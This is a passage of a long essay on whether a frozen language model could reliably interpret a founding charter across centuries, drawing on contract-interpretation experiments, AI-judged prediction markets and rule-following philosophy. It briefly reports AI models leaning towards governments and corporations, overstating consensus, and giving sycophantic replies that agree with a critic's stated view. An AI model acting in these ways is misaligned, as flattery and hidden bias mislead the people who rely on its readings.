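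A fresh copy may also reject a correct conclusion that depends on facts it lacks, as a chemist of 1750 would have rejected the summary "water is made of two gases". Forethought asks what counts as drift and what counts as reacting properly to new information, and answers that it depends on the goal. For a charter, it depends on which kind of original meaning the settlers want. New facts shouldn't change the applications the founders expected, but on Dworkin's view they can change the right application of a concept.

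A vote among copies can't correct a mistake they all share. If all the copies would misread one case in five in the same way, adding more copies can't bring the error rate below 20%. Some shared beliefs are not mistakes. If every copy assumes that a person is in one place at a time because every founder assumed it, that assumption is part of what the settlers wanted to find out. The harm comes from shared beliefs that the founders didn't hold.

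Post-training is a likely source of these leanings. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 difficult questions about what is reasonable in law. The models' answers were generally in line with people's but varied less, and they appeared to lean towards the government and corporations. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of comparisons. If an interpreter had a similar lean, every copy would share it, and it would do the most damage to clauses that protect people from officials.

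Copies of a model could also share mistakes that come from the customs of the founders' era. In Arbel and Hoffman's experiment, the models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work. An interpreter could make the same kind of mistake wherever the founders had deliberately departed from the customs of their time, and its copies would then tend to agree on the custom the founders had rejected.

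A vote also can't supply a fact that every briefing leaves out. If no clerk thinks to explain automatic hearings, every copy will vote without that information.

Discussion might reveal such gaps, since one copy's questions could expose another's assumptions. But it also makes the copies less independent, and models seem to agree too readily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found this when models re-enacted discussions that groups of people had held. In one comparison of 45 groups, most with two to five members, 44 had started with more than one answer, so the models had real disagreements to work through. The settlers should record each copy's answer before discussion and keep it with the final result, because a unanimous result could hide an initial even split.

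Founders could also store several interpreters that different teams had trained separately, since disagreement between them can reveal that a rule is unclear. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models judged whether a chatbot's responses complied with a set of rules. For a rule about recognising a right to universal equality and fair treatment, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than 85% of the scenarios. Five copies of one model might have agreed every time, which would have made the rule seem much clearer than it was. Separately trained models would still all lack whatever was missing from the writing of their era.

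Resetting copies also raises a moral problem. Forethought notes that it would be seriously wrong to treat human minds this way, and that AI systems might matter morally too. The settlers would be starting and stopping a dozen minds to decide whether an officer had wronged another mind by pausing her, so they ought to ask whether they are wronging the interpreters as well.

If the copies still disagree, Forethought suggests that a cautious institution could choose an option that isn't ideal but avoids catastrophe. The officer could resume the engineer and give her a hearing while the settlers argue, which would use some computing time. That seems sensible, but it relies on the settlers' own view that pausing her wrongly would be worse than running her unnecessarily.

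## Agreeing in advance on a model as interpreter

If people choose how to consult a model only after a dispute has begun, each side can look for the model or the question that favours it. Founders could prevent some of this by writing the choice into their charter. Versions of this idea already exist for commercial contracts and betting markets, where the people who make an agreement are alive to test it. Research on contracts also provides some evidence of what a model does when a text doesn't address a question.

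### Naming the model in the contract

The proposal for contracts grew out of what Arbel and Hoffman call generative interpretation, the use of a language model to estimate what the parties to a contract meant. Their opening example in *Generative Interpretation* was a lawsuit over Hurricane Katrina. Insurers had excluded damage from "flood", and homeowners argued that the word didn't cover water released by human negligence. A federal appeals court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises, then ruled for the insurers. Arbel and Hoffman instead used ten models that turn a phrase into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that related phrases get similar lists. They compared the exclusion with descriptions of various kinds of damage by their cosine distance:

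cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists when drawn as arrows. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a distance of 1 − 24 ÷ 25, or 0.04, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a distance of 1. Descriptions of both natural and human-caused floods were close to the exclusion, and phrases such as "tears of joy" were further away. Arbel and Hoffman thought this supported the court, but added that a judge still has to decide how close is close enough.

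They also mentioned in passing that parties might one day choose such a method in their contracts. In 2026, Arbel and Hoffman developed this into the choice-of-model clause, which names the model that will interpret gaps in the contract. Their sample clause sends any dispute about an omitted or ambiguous term first to a named model, used under an agreed protocol. The parties could also name a panel of models with a rule for ties, or reserve some kinds of gap for a court. Contracts already specify which country's law applies, and occasionally which dictionary. The advantage is that the parties choose the model before they know what they will dispute.

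Arbel and Hoffman would have a court treat the model's output as evidence, which the other side could challenge or answer with a query of its own. A judge would still decide the case and give reasons for the decision.

Their sample clause covers the named version "or any successor", and they think a clause that names no version should also cover later ones, as references to technical standards usually do. Parties who want a frozen model would have to say so. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test by staff of Kleros, a company that settles disputes with crowdsourced jurors. They gave 99 real complaints against a cryptocurrency exchange to two successive versions of Claude, with identical instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer 14 times, but Opus 4.8 did so only five times, because it put a stricter burden of proof on customers.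 A company that ran this test before drafting its contract could name the version that favored it.

The choice-of-model clause is still only a proposal. In *Contract MadLibs*, Hoffman guesses that if anyone takes it up, it will appear first in arbitration. The American Arbitration Association already offers an AI Arbitrator, which both parties must agree to use, but they don't choose the model. According to *International Arbitration*, from the law firm Akin Gump, it handles only low-value construction disputes that can be settled on documents. A human arbitrator issues the final award, according to Mondaq.

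### Fixing the judge before the betting starts

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and someone has to decide whether it did. This can be hard. Traders staked more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, then disagreed over whether his outfit counted as one. In January 2026, Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who works with the research lab of the investment firm a16z, proposed a remedy in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. Whoever opens a market would specify the exact version of a language model, the exact prompt and the sources the model may consult. A blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, would hold these details from the start. After the event, the model would run as specified and its answer would determine who got paid.

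Some prediction markets already use a model agreed on in advance. In April, Gensyn (2026) launched Delphi, a platform where AI models decide the outcomes of markets. The creator of each market chooses the model up front, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*. For some markets, Delphi also issues a receipt with the model, the full prompt and a hash of the computation, so that anyone can rerun the computation. FalconX's *Innovations in Prediction Markets* points out that the receipt proves only that the computation was correct, not that the facts supplied to the model were true. A settlement would have the same problem with the briefings it gave its model. Gensyn, which competes with the largest markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, says in *The Prediction Markets We Were Promised* that they still rely on human discretion.

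Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes. He thinks it needs to be predictable rather than perfect, because traders who know its tendencies can account for them in the price, and anyone who dislikes the model can stay out of the market. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, is more wary of relying on one model, because a single judge has all of its model's flaws and no way to correct them.

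Hall's defence is much weaker for a charter. A trader can inspect the judge before placing a bet, but someone born in the settlement two centuries after its founding never had the chance to refuse it. A better price can't compensate that person for a bad reading, either. Predictable answers, like the rulings of Kieffaber's Judge.AI, would help the settlers plan but wouldn't show them what the founders meant.

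### Two gaps, and an experiment in reply

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that anyone who uses a model to interpret legal texts has to close two gaps. The first is a reliability gap, because small changes to the model, its settings or the question can change the answer, often by enough to change who wins the case. The second is an epistemic gap, because even a perfectly consistent method may measure the wrong thing. They compare such a method to finding the sun's temperature by surveying people who buy breakfast cereal. A large, careful survey would give a stable figure, but it would measure what shoppers believe about the sun.

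Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that researchers can't close the epistemic gap in the usual way, by checking the method against known answers, because there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". A court's decision is final but may still be wrong about what the parties meant, so a model that agrees with judges may also be wrong.

On reliability, Arbel and Hoffman reply that human readers are inconsistent too. They recalculated Jonathan Choi's results and found that rewording seldom changed GPT-4.1's verdict in three of his five contract disputes, though it often did in the other two. On the epistemic gap, they point to the experiment with hidden terms, in which the researchers knew the right answer because they had removed it from a signed contract.

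Arbel and Hoffman used three contracts from court files that were unlikely to be in any model's training data. The first was between a booking agency and a touring rapper. The hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission even if the show never took place, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. In the dispute they invented, the rapper slips, falls and has to cancel. The second contract was between an injured worker and his law firm, and the hidden clause required him to pay the firm's full fee if he settled without telling it. The third was between a bottle maker and a tea company. Its hidden clause let the bottle maker charge for stock it had produced based on a forecast, even if the tea company never ordered it.

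Readers chose among four possible outcomes, so random guessing would average 25%. The 465 ordinary readers averaged 55%, but their scores ranged from 32% on the rapper's contract to 71% on the law firm's. The 48 lawyers and judges averaged 59%. Six models, each run twenty times, averaged 88%.

The bottle contract was the hardest for the experts. Hoffman reports that 37.5% of the lawyers got it right, compared with 61.6% of ordinary readers. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong thought the tea company would have to pay only for bottles on a signed purchase order. That arrangement is sensible and probably the usual one, but these companies had agreed on something else. The models did better, answering correctly in 84 of 120 runs. But when Arbel and Hoffman asked a follow-up question about what price the bottle maker could charge, none of those 84 runs gave the right answer. Nearly all gave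 the price printed elsewhere in the contract.

The experiment is a good reply to the claim that nobody can ever test such a method, but a weaker reply about meaning, because it tests whether a reader can recover a sentence that once existed. The founders never wrote such a sentence about the paused copy. Even in contracts, a real gap may be harder to fill than an artificial one, since a term the parties did write tends to leave traces in the rest of the document. Another section of the rapper's contract, for example, preserved the agency's right to commission if the artist cancelled. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge the difference and say they aren't sure whether unwritten terms would have been stranger than written ones.

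They also chose contracts partly because lawyers broadly agree that interpreting one should give the parties what they intended. Lawyers don't agree on this aim for constitutions. An experiment that hid clauses of a charter could show that a model is good at predicting what founders write, but settlers who wanted the original public meaning would need a different test.

### Where founders broke with their age

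Arbel and Hoffman also tried to separate what the models learned from each contract from what they already expected of contracts in general. They repeated the test, giving the models only the contract's title and the dispute. They then rewrote each contract to favour the other side, keeping the questions and answers the same. In a separate study, six models predicted one hidden clause in each of 119 recent commercial contracts, and another model classified the clauses by whether they followed or reversed the usual legal or market rule.

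| What the models read | Chose the original answer |
|---|---|
| Three contracts, complete except for the hidden term | 88% |
| Only the title and the dispute | 68% |
| The three contracts rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| 119 recent contracts, all clauses | 87% |
| Clauses that followed the usual rule | 93.6% |
| Clauses that reversed it | 59.8% |

The models scored 43 points above guessing without seeing the contract and 63 points above with it. So general expectations could account for about two-thirds of their success, which is also Arbel and Hoffman's estimate. These scores are averages across three contracts. Removing the text reduced accuracy to little better than chance for the rapper's contract but made no significant difference for the other two.

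The 60% score for the rewritten contracts appears to be the share of answers that stayed the same even though the contract now pointed the other way. As Hoffman describes the test, a model that changed its prediction to suit the new text became "incorrect". Compared with giving the models no contract, the genuine text raised their score by 20 points when it supported the original answer, but the reversed text lowered it by only eight. With only three contracts, this result is merely suggestive, but Arbel and Hoffman themselves call the models excessively obstinate here.

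The 119 contracts are better evidence. The models erred about six times as often on clauses that reversed the usual rule as on clauses that followed it. All six models missed the same five contracts, and all five clauses were classified as reversals. One of them let a company transfer its licence to anyone without asking the licensor. A model classified the clauses as an exploratory exercise, and Arbel and Hoffman call the result suggestive. Even so, it fits what happened with the bottle contract, where the lawyers' experience of ordinary deals led them to misread an unusual one.

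A founding text is likely to contain many reversals of earlier practice, because people often write one to do something differently. Suppose that almost every ship's charter in the founders' day let a captain lock people up without a hearing in an emergency. The founders knew of a captain who had abused this power, so they left the exception out of their charter. Three centuries later, an officer confines a settler for a week during a coolant leak, and the settlers ask whether the clause on confinement has an unwritten exception for emergencies. An interpreter trained on text from the founders' era will have hundreds of charters with that exception in its training data. It may well read the exception into this charter too, and so restore the rule the founders rejected.

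Asking several models would not reliably expose the error. In the 119 contracts, all six models agreed on the right answer 87 times and on the same wrong answer twice, so a unanimous answer was right about 98% of the time. But both unanimous mistakes were about clauses that reversed the usual rule. If the settlers relied on unanimity, they would have the least protection where the founders had been most original.

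The results also suggest that founders could reduce this problem by putting more clues in the charter. A model that recited the usual rule would have scored close to zero on the reversals. The models scored almost 60%, so they must have picked up clues from the rest of the contract. Founders could explain in the preamble that they left out the emergency exception on purpose, describe the captain who abused it, and use the same principle in the clauses about searches and rationing. To find out which clauses need this treatment, they could hide each clause of the draft in turn and ask the model to predict it. The ones it got wrong would be a rough list of the places where the charter differs from what was usual when it was written.

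### Testing the charter before adopting it

Parties who know which model will interpret their contract have an obvious reason to test how it reads the draft before they sign. Arbel and Hoffman expect this to change what silence in a contract means. At present, a contract may be silent because nobody thought of a problem, because the parties agreed and saw no need to write it down, or because they disagreed and preferred not to fight about it. Courts mostly treat these silences alike because they look the same from outside. Testing should remove many of the oversights, so the remaining gaps are more likely to be deliberate.

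Founders could do the same on a larger scale by collecting, say, a thousand possible cases, some from their own people and some from the model, and asking the model how the charter applies to each. Suppose it says that a doctor may keep an infectious passenger in her cabin for a week without a hearing. If the founders accept that answer and leave the text unchanged, they have endorsed the charter's silence on the question. Arbel and Hoffman compare an endorsed silence to a document that a contract adopts by reference. The model's answer is then part of what the founders agreed to, which closes the epistemic gap for such readings, because no one needs to ask whether they match some independent truth about the founders' meaning.

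If the founders dislike the model's answer, they can amend the clause and ask again. They might add that any quarantine longer than two days requires a hearing, and then check that the new wording hasn't changed how the model interprets the rest of the charter.

An overlooked silence is a gap in the text that nobody noticed. For example, the clause may not say whether it applies to a passenger whom doctors keep unconscious for the whole voyage. Once the test includes that case, the founders can settle it. But they can't endorse an answer to a question that nobody asked, and the cases that trouble the settlers most may be ones that the founders couldn't imagine and their model couldn't generate. For these, the interpreter's answer would be evidence of what the founders might have said, but not something they had voted on.

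A deliberate compromise is a different case. If half the founders believe that a machine could be a person and half think this absurd, they might leave "person" undefined so that both halves can sign. If the model then interprets the word as excluding machines, the first half may sign anyway, hoping the question never comes up. Arbel and Hoffman discuss the same situation in contracts. Some lawyers would say that a party who saw the model's prediction and signed has consented to it, but others would say that the party had declined to agree to exactly that.

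The settlers could not tell these silences apart from the charter alone. The founders would have to record each case, the model's answer, and whether they had accepted it, rejected it or failed to agree. The record would be useful even if the model later failed to run, because the settlers could still read the endorsed answers. It would also show how far the endorsement extends. A thousand approved readings would give the settlers reason to trust the interpreter's next reading of a similar case, but would not mean the founders had approved whatever it may say about copied minds.

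Testing would make the choice of model political. The Kleros staff warn in Wolters Kluwer that a company has every incentive to name a model that tends to rule in its favour, and a faction among the founders would have the same incentive. As a precaution, the founders could choose the model before anyone had seen how it interpreted the draft, and change only the text after that.

### Settling what the text left open

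Suppose the founders were evenly split on whether copies are people, so they compromised by leaving the word "person" open. Two hundred years later, a settler asks the interpreter whether a copy counts as a person, and it answers no. That answer settles the question in favor of half the founders, without a vote, even though both halves had agreed not to settle it.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) names this problem "ambiguity collapse", which happens when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model produces just one, without the argument and negotiation by which people would normally choose. The paper includes vague terms as well as strictly ambiguous ones. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it could refer to physical or emotional harm, whereas "tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply. "Confined"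 is both. It may mean held in a place or deprived of the power to act, and even with the first meaning, it is unclear how large the place must be before someone in it is no longer confined.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a school district in Iowa that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue in 2023. The Bible is a borderline case under that rule. A yes or no answer would conceal this, and a short explanation of why the case was difficult might have served the district better. They describe this risk but do not measure how often it occurs. A capable model can list several readings if asked, but is more likely to omit them when the user demands a verdict.

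They identify two consequences that would matter particularly to a settlement. One, which they call interpretive lock-in, is that the first answer to an open question can become the standard one as people cite it and build on it. Human courts can avoid this by, for example, deciding a case on narrow grounds or declining to decide it yet. The other consequence is coalition fracture. Diplomats often write vague clauses so that states with different aims can sign the same treaty, and such an agreement may break down when someone makes the wording precise.

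The risk of splitting the coalition is also a reason not to test everything before adoption. If the founders run the model on the clause and the result is that machines are not persons, half of them may refuse to sign a charter they would otherwise have accepted. A thorough test could therefore leave the settlement without a charter. The founders might reasonably leave a few questions out of the test, provided they also kept those questions away from the interpreter afterwards. Arbel and Hoffman's clause allows this, since parties can reserve certain kinds of gap for a court.

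Having the model report probabilities would help less than it seems. Arbel and Hoffman imagine a model that gives 87% to one reading of the bottle contract and 11% to another. Those numbers make sense if there is a fact to recover, such as what the companies would have written. But a model might give 60% to "a copy is not a person" because the founders probably thought so, because 60% of them thought so, or because its training data happened to contain more text on that side. The settlers would have to ask separately what the text settles, what most founders would have preferred, and whether the founders disagreed.

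Disagreement between separately trained models about a clause can be a sign of an open question, but people may be tempted to get rid of it. In one study, a panel of models applied Anthropic's written rules to the same scenarios and often disagreed, for example about what counts as a benefit to humanity. The researchers wanted to refine such rules until the disagreement disappeared. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about these things too. They would have been more worried if all the models had agreed, because the shared reading would have looked like the only correct one.

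The settlers may still need an answer, since the officer has to know whether to resume the engineer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that someone often has to pick one interpretation. If the interpreter reports that the charter leaves the question open, the settlers' assembly can decide it, and everyone will know that the assembly made the decision. But if the interpreter picks an interpretation itself, the settlers may go on believing that the founders decided the question.

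### A text that trains its own reader

Founders could also train the interpreter on the charter itself. Anthropic does something similar with the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, which sets out the values the company wants its models to have. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone make weapons that could cause mass casualties, but it mostly explains the reasons for its guidance. Because Anthropic uses the constitution in training, it helps shape the model that will later interpret it.

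Where the constitution is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent. Claude should judge this by the text, Anthropic's explanations and views on particular cases, and Anthropic's broader intentions as Claude understands them. Founders must also choose which kind of original meaning later readers should follow. Anthropic combines several kinds and uses coherence to reconcile them, which is closer to Dworkin's approach than to a search for original public meaning.

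A rule of coherence could help with the paused copy. If the charter elsewhere gives copies wages and a vote, it would be odd to read "person" as excluding them. But the rule could also undo a compromise. Suppose one faction of founders had insisted that copies could own property and another that they could never hold office. The charter might then be incoherent because that was the only version both factions would sign, and an interpreter that looked for the most coherent reading would tend to favour one faction.

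The constitutional scholar Michael Dorf compared Anthropic's approach with originalism in *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude*, on the blog Dorf on Law. Anthropic writes that models need to apply broad principles, not just follow specific rules mechanically, to show good judgement in new situations. Dorf suggested that replacing "models" with "Justices of the Supreme Court" would make that sentence a case against originalism, at least the kind that turns broad constitutional language into fixed historical rules.

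Dorf put this to Claude, which largely agreed. It asked, much as Dworkin had about the death penalty, whether the American founders' acceptance of flogging was part of what their ban on cruel and unusual punishments meant or a failure to apply their own principle. Claude also pointed out that people often defend originalism as a way to stop unelected judges from imposing their own values, a concern that doesn't carry over directly to a chatbot. Dorf found the replies useful but a bit sycophantic. They are weak evidence for his view because he had told Claude at the start that he was a critic of originalism.

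Anthropic's approach compares less favourably when the authors are dead. Anthropic can rely on Claude's judgement partly because it can see how Claude applies the document, then revise the text or train the next model differently. The founders could do this only while they were alive. After their deaths, if an interpreter with broad discretion misunderstood their principles, nobody would be able to say so. An interpreter that kept to the cases they expected might give no useful guidance about a copied mind.

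Training an interpreter on the text also makes its approval less informative. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that training shapes Claude's endorsement of the document, so it doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. If the founders trained their interpreter on the charter and their preferred readings, its agreement with those readings would show mainly that the training had worked. They could keep a second model from the same era that had never seen the charter in training, and give it the text to read. If the two models differed on "person", the settlers would know that the difference came from what the founders had taught the first model, not from how people of the founders' time used the word.

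## Who interprets the interpreter

Suppose the settlers have rebuilt the machine, loaded the original weights and briefed the interpreter fairly about the paused engineer, and it has answered. The answer is in a language that nobody in the settlement grew up speaking. Everyone who could have vouched for it is dead, and the officer who paused the engineer would rather ignore it. The sixth premise of the argument for a frozen interpreter was that later people can understand its answers, check them and have reason to follow them. An answer can meet some of these conditions and not others. The settlers might understand it perfectly and have no idea whether it was right, or be sure it was right and still see no reason to obey it.

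### Understanding the answer

Ludwig Wittgenstein described the underlying problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A signpost doesn't show whether to walk the way its finger points or the opposite way. A second sign could explain the first, but a traveller could misread that too. He also imagined a table with written signs in one column and pictures in the other. We could add arrows to match the signs with the pictures, then a rule for reading the arrows, and so on without end. An interpretation, he wrote, "hangs in the air along with what it interprets" and can't support it. If the settlers don't know what "confined" meant and the interpreter explains it in forty more words of the same old language, they may misread those words too.

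A dictionary leaves its readers in that position. A model that can converse may not, because its users can try out an understanding and have it corrected. Wittgenstein thought that practice ended the regress. People follow signposts as they do because others trained them to, within a custom of using signposts, not because they hold the right theory. To teach a word to someone who lacks the concept, he would give examples, let the pupil continue, and accept or reject the result. A language model can do most of this in writing.

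A hypothetical settler named Ines has learned the founders' language from books. She reads in the interpreter's answer that an officer may not ordinarily hold a person without a hearing. In her own speech, "ordinarily" has come to mean "by order", so she thinks the clause forbids formal orders of detention but permits an officer to lock someone up on impulse. The sentence doesn't look odd to her, so she doesn't ask what it means.

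Now suppose she tests herself by making up a case in which an officer loses his temper and shuts a cook in a cupboard. She predicts that the interpreter will find no breach, but it finds one. She then knows that she has misread something and can reread the words to find out what. Once she has correctly predicted the answers to, say, 48 of 50 new cases, she has good evidence that she understands how the interpreter applies the clause, at least in cases of that kind.

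Wittgenstein held that an explanation has to prevent only the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every imaginable one, which is why a conversation about meaning can end. But somebody has to notice the misunderstandings that do occur. Ines noticed hers only because a prediction she made failed, and she would not have found it if someone had just asked her whether she understood.

For most of the clause, then, conversation probably does stop the regress. Wittgenstein called the common behaviour of mankind the system of reference by which we interpret an unknown language, and Ines still eats, sleeps and hates being shut in, much as the founders did. The regress continues where the settlers' lives have stopped resembling the founders'. If Ines's closest friend is a copy who pauses every night, Ines may describe the paused engineer as "resting". The interpreter, which has only her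 descriptions and cannot see what she does, will not classify resting as confinement. The interpretation of "confined" then depends on the interpretation of "resting".

Ines's skill also gives her power. If only a dozen people in each generation can talk to the interpreter, everyone else has to trust them. The settlers could have their own models translate the answers, but those models may have learned the old language from the same dozen people. One safeguard is to have a different translator translate the answer back into the founders' language, then ask the interpreter whether the result matches its original answer. This would catch a mistake by one translator, but not one that both make. If both believe that "ordinarily" meant "by order", the first will translate it as "by order", the second will change it back to "ordinarily", and the interpreter will confirm the match.

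### Checking it when no founder is alive

Even settlers who know the old language well may not be able to recognise a false answer by its sound. In the test by Grigorian and Yaghoobian, the two scholars mistook much genuine Victorian prose for machine output. One dismissed a passage by Trollope as bad writing that imitated a familiar rhythm. The other rejected a passage by Dickens because he thought "brick-and-mortar" dated from the 1990s, and accepted a paragraph from the model because it was so boring. Two readers are a very small sample, but they were experts reading their own language from less than two centuries earlier.

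The founders could leave better evidence when they survey their own people to test the interpreter before departure. They could record the answers, votes and reasons for several hundred cases, then seal the records and keep them out of the interpreter's training data and the settlers' hands. The sealed answers would be ground truth about what the founders thought of those cases, even if, as Grimmelmann and colleagues argue, legal meaning has no accessible ground truth.

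Here is an invented result for a set of 400:

| Kind of case | Example | Cases | Interpreter agrees with the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founders found the answer clear | An officer locks a settler in a storeroom | 200 | 194 |
| The founders divided, with a clear majority | A doctor sedates a violent passenger for a week | 150 | 123 |
| The founders decided that the charter left it open | A captain forbids a mutineer to speak to anyone | 50 | 18 |

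Overall, the interpreter agrees with the founders in 335 cases, or 84%. To judge that figure, the settlers need to compare it with a simple baseline. If the founders had found a breach in 70% of the cases, a machine that always answered "breach" would score 70%. The last row of the table is the most worrying, because the interpreter ruled on 32 of the 50 cases that the founders had left open.

The founders could have run the same test on the day they left. With the same weights, questions and random seeds, they would have got the same 335. So settlers who open the set three hundred years later learn almost nothing new about the model, but they can test everything around it, including the rebuilt machine, the manual and the clerks.

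To test the clerks, the founders could store each case as a short film with a written briefing. A clerk watches the film and writes a new briefing for the interpreter. If the interpreter's answers match the founders' in 335 cases when it is given the founders' briefings, but in only 260 when it is given the clerks', the settlers should retrain the clerks.

The sealed cases would be more informative about any model that didn't exist when the founders left, such as a successor to the interpreter or the settlers' own best model. But people would discuss the cases after seeing them, and later models would learn the answers from those discussions, so the settlers would have to ration the cases. A stock of 1,200 would allow a hundred every 25 years for three centuries. A hundred cases would give only a rough measure, since a model whose true rate of agreement was 90% would usually score between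 84 and 96.

### Cases the founders never imagined

Even a perfect score would not show that the interpreter was right about the paused engineer. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add 2 repeatedly and passes every test up to 1000. When asked to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists he is going on in the same way.

Saul Kripke turned this into a sharper puzzle in 1982. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents it, someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 for everything else, so the right answer is 5. Every sum the person had done before fits both rules. Citing a general instruction the person had learned doesn't help,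 because the sceptic can give its words a deviant meaning too.

Kripke agreed that nobody sane would believe in quus. Most people would say that addition is the more natural rule, though Kripke didn't think simplicity solved the philosophical puzzle. The settlers' version is harder to dismiss because both rules are reasonable. "Person" in the charter might mean anyone who has a mind and can be wronged, or it might mean a living human being. If everyone in the sealed cases is a living human being with a mind, two interpreters, one following each rule, could both score 400 out of 400 and still give opposite answers about the engineer.

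The founders could narrow this gap with cases that separate the rival readings they think of. They could ask about an ape that uses sign language, a patient with no brain activity, or a chatbot that begs its owner not to delete it. They could even describe an imaginary copy, but they would be guessing about something they had never lived with, and they would always miss some distinctions.

The founders may also have had no answer for the interpreter to match. Wittgenstein asked what we should say about a chair that vanishes when we go to fetch it, reappears and then vanishes again. We have no rule for whether to call it a chair, and he thought we get on well without one. Similarly, the founders might have known exactly what they meant by "person" and still have had no rule for someone stored on a disk.

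Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, gives a reason to doubt that it would be enough for the settlers to look inside the machine instead. Any physical calculator eventually breaks down, so its outputs never match multiplication for all numbers. They might equally match what Burgess calls "nultiplication", which gives the product up to some enormous number and zero after that. To say that the machine is multiplying and sometimes malfunctions, we have to know what it is supposed to do. We can look to the designer's intentions if someone designed the machine, but if it had fallen from the sky, we could not learn this from anything physical about it.

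The settlers can check the hardware by comparing a run with the stored weights. Whether the weights themselves misread the charter depends on what the founders wanted the interpreter to do, so the founders have another reason to record which kind of original meaning they want.

Burgess remarks that you can't ask a machine whether it is multiplying or nultiplying. The settlers could ask the interpreter which meaning of "person" it is applying, but its reply would be another output from the same weights, and they would have no independent way to confirm it.

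The weights, the question and the seed completely determine what the interpreter will output about the engineer, but that doesn't mean the founders had a view about her. They never saw the answer or approved it. Wittgenstein noticed that we talk about a machine's future movements as if they were objects already lying in a drawer, and we may be tempted to talk as if the founders' view of the engineer had been in the file all along.

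### Who puts the question

All of this assumes that somebody consults the interpreter. The officer doesn't want to, and the engineer can't, because he has paused her. If only the injured party may ask, the clause will protect people held in storerooms but not paused copies. If only the governing council may ask, it will protect nobody from the council. The founders could instead let anyone ask on another person's behalf, or require an official to consult the interpreter before any detention longer than a day. They couldn't write a rule about pausing, since they don't know it will exist, but they could cover "anyone whom an officer prevents from asking".

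Whoever asks the question also chooses its wording, which can affect the answer. "Is a copy a person?" calls for a definition, and the founders' usage may well exclude her, while "Did the founders want officers to be able to do this to someone without hearing her?" calls for an answer about purpose. Either question can be asked honestly. The settlers could let each side submit one and publish both answers, since an official who can ask in private can also withhold the answer.

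After the interpreter answers, someone has to decide whether to obey. The founders might write in the charter that "the interpreter's reading shall prevail". But the council could object that a rebuilt machine isn't "the interpreter", or that a reply leaving the matter open isn't a "reading". Someone then has to interpret the clause itself. If the interpreter does this, it rules on the extent of its own authority, and if the council does, it can free itself from any answer it dislikes.

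Adding another sentence to the charter would not end this, for the same reason that adding another sign could not fix the meaning of the signpost. The interpreter has authority only as long as people are in the habit of acting on its answers. The founders can encourage that habit by having the settlement use the interpreter for small matters from the start, because a council that has never consulted it will find it easy to explain away its answers when something important is at stake.

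### Two settlements with the same file

Suppose the founders send out two ships with the same charter, weights and seeds. Their settlements, Ashby and Corran, are six light-years apart. In Ashby, copies pause themselves every night to save power, and the clerks describe pausing as a kind of sleep. In Corran, pausing began after a mutiny, when the winners switched off the losers, and the clerks describe it as a kind of imprisonment. In each settlement, an officer pauses an engineer without asking her. Ashby's interpreter finds no breach of the charter, and Corran's finds one.

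The two models are identical, which either settlement can confirm by giving its own copy the other's briefing. That should produce the other's answer. The disagreement comes from the briefings, and it may be legitimate, since an unexpected pause might really be a minor nuisance in Ashby and a threat in Corran. Or the clerks may have picked up local attitudes and described much the same act in different words. People who know the models are identical may expect their readings to agree, and blame the interpreter when they don't.

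Forethought tentatively suggests that an institution with very complex goals would prefer to interpret them centrally, as far as communication allows. It could then devote a lot of resources to getting difficult readings right. Officials elsewhere would need only a decent idea of what the centre would decide and a willingness to follow it. Supervisors could check an official's predictions by asking the centre, but would find it much harder to check whether the official's own understanding of a complicated set of values was close enough. An official who met a strange case would ask instead of guessing. If a case had no clear answer, the centre could pick one for everyone to coordinate on. Separate interpreters might come to hold slightly different values, and the resulting conflict could do more harm than an imperfect reading.

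A centre is also a single point of failure. Forethought would have several sources of interpretation settle their disagreements before anyone relies on the result. Over interstellar distances, though, the main problem is delay. If Ashby is the centre, Corran has to wait at least twelve years for a reading, or twenty-four if Ashby needs to ask something first. That may be fast enough for revising a constitution, but it is too slow for deciding whether to resume an engineer this month.

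A frozen model also makes the centre less necessary. Corran's copy will give the same reading as Ashby's from the same briefing, so Corran doesn't need Ashby's interpreter, but Ashby's clerks could still help. Each settlement could act on its own readings provisionally and send the other a description of any important case. At 100 bits per second, the interstellar rate given earlier for sending a whole model, a 6,000-word description would take less than an hour to send. Twelve years later, Corran would receive the briefing that Ashby's clerks wrote for the same case. If that briefing reversed the answer, both settlements would know that the answer depended on how people described the case.

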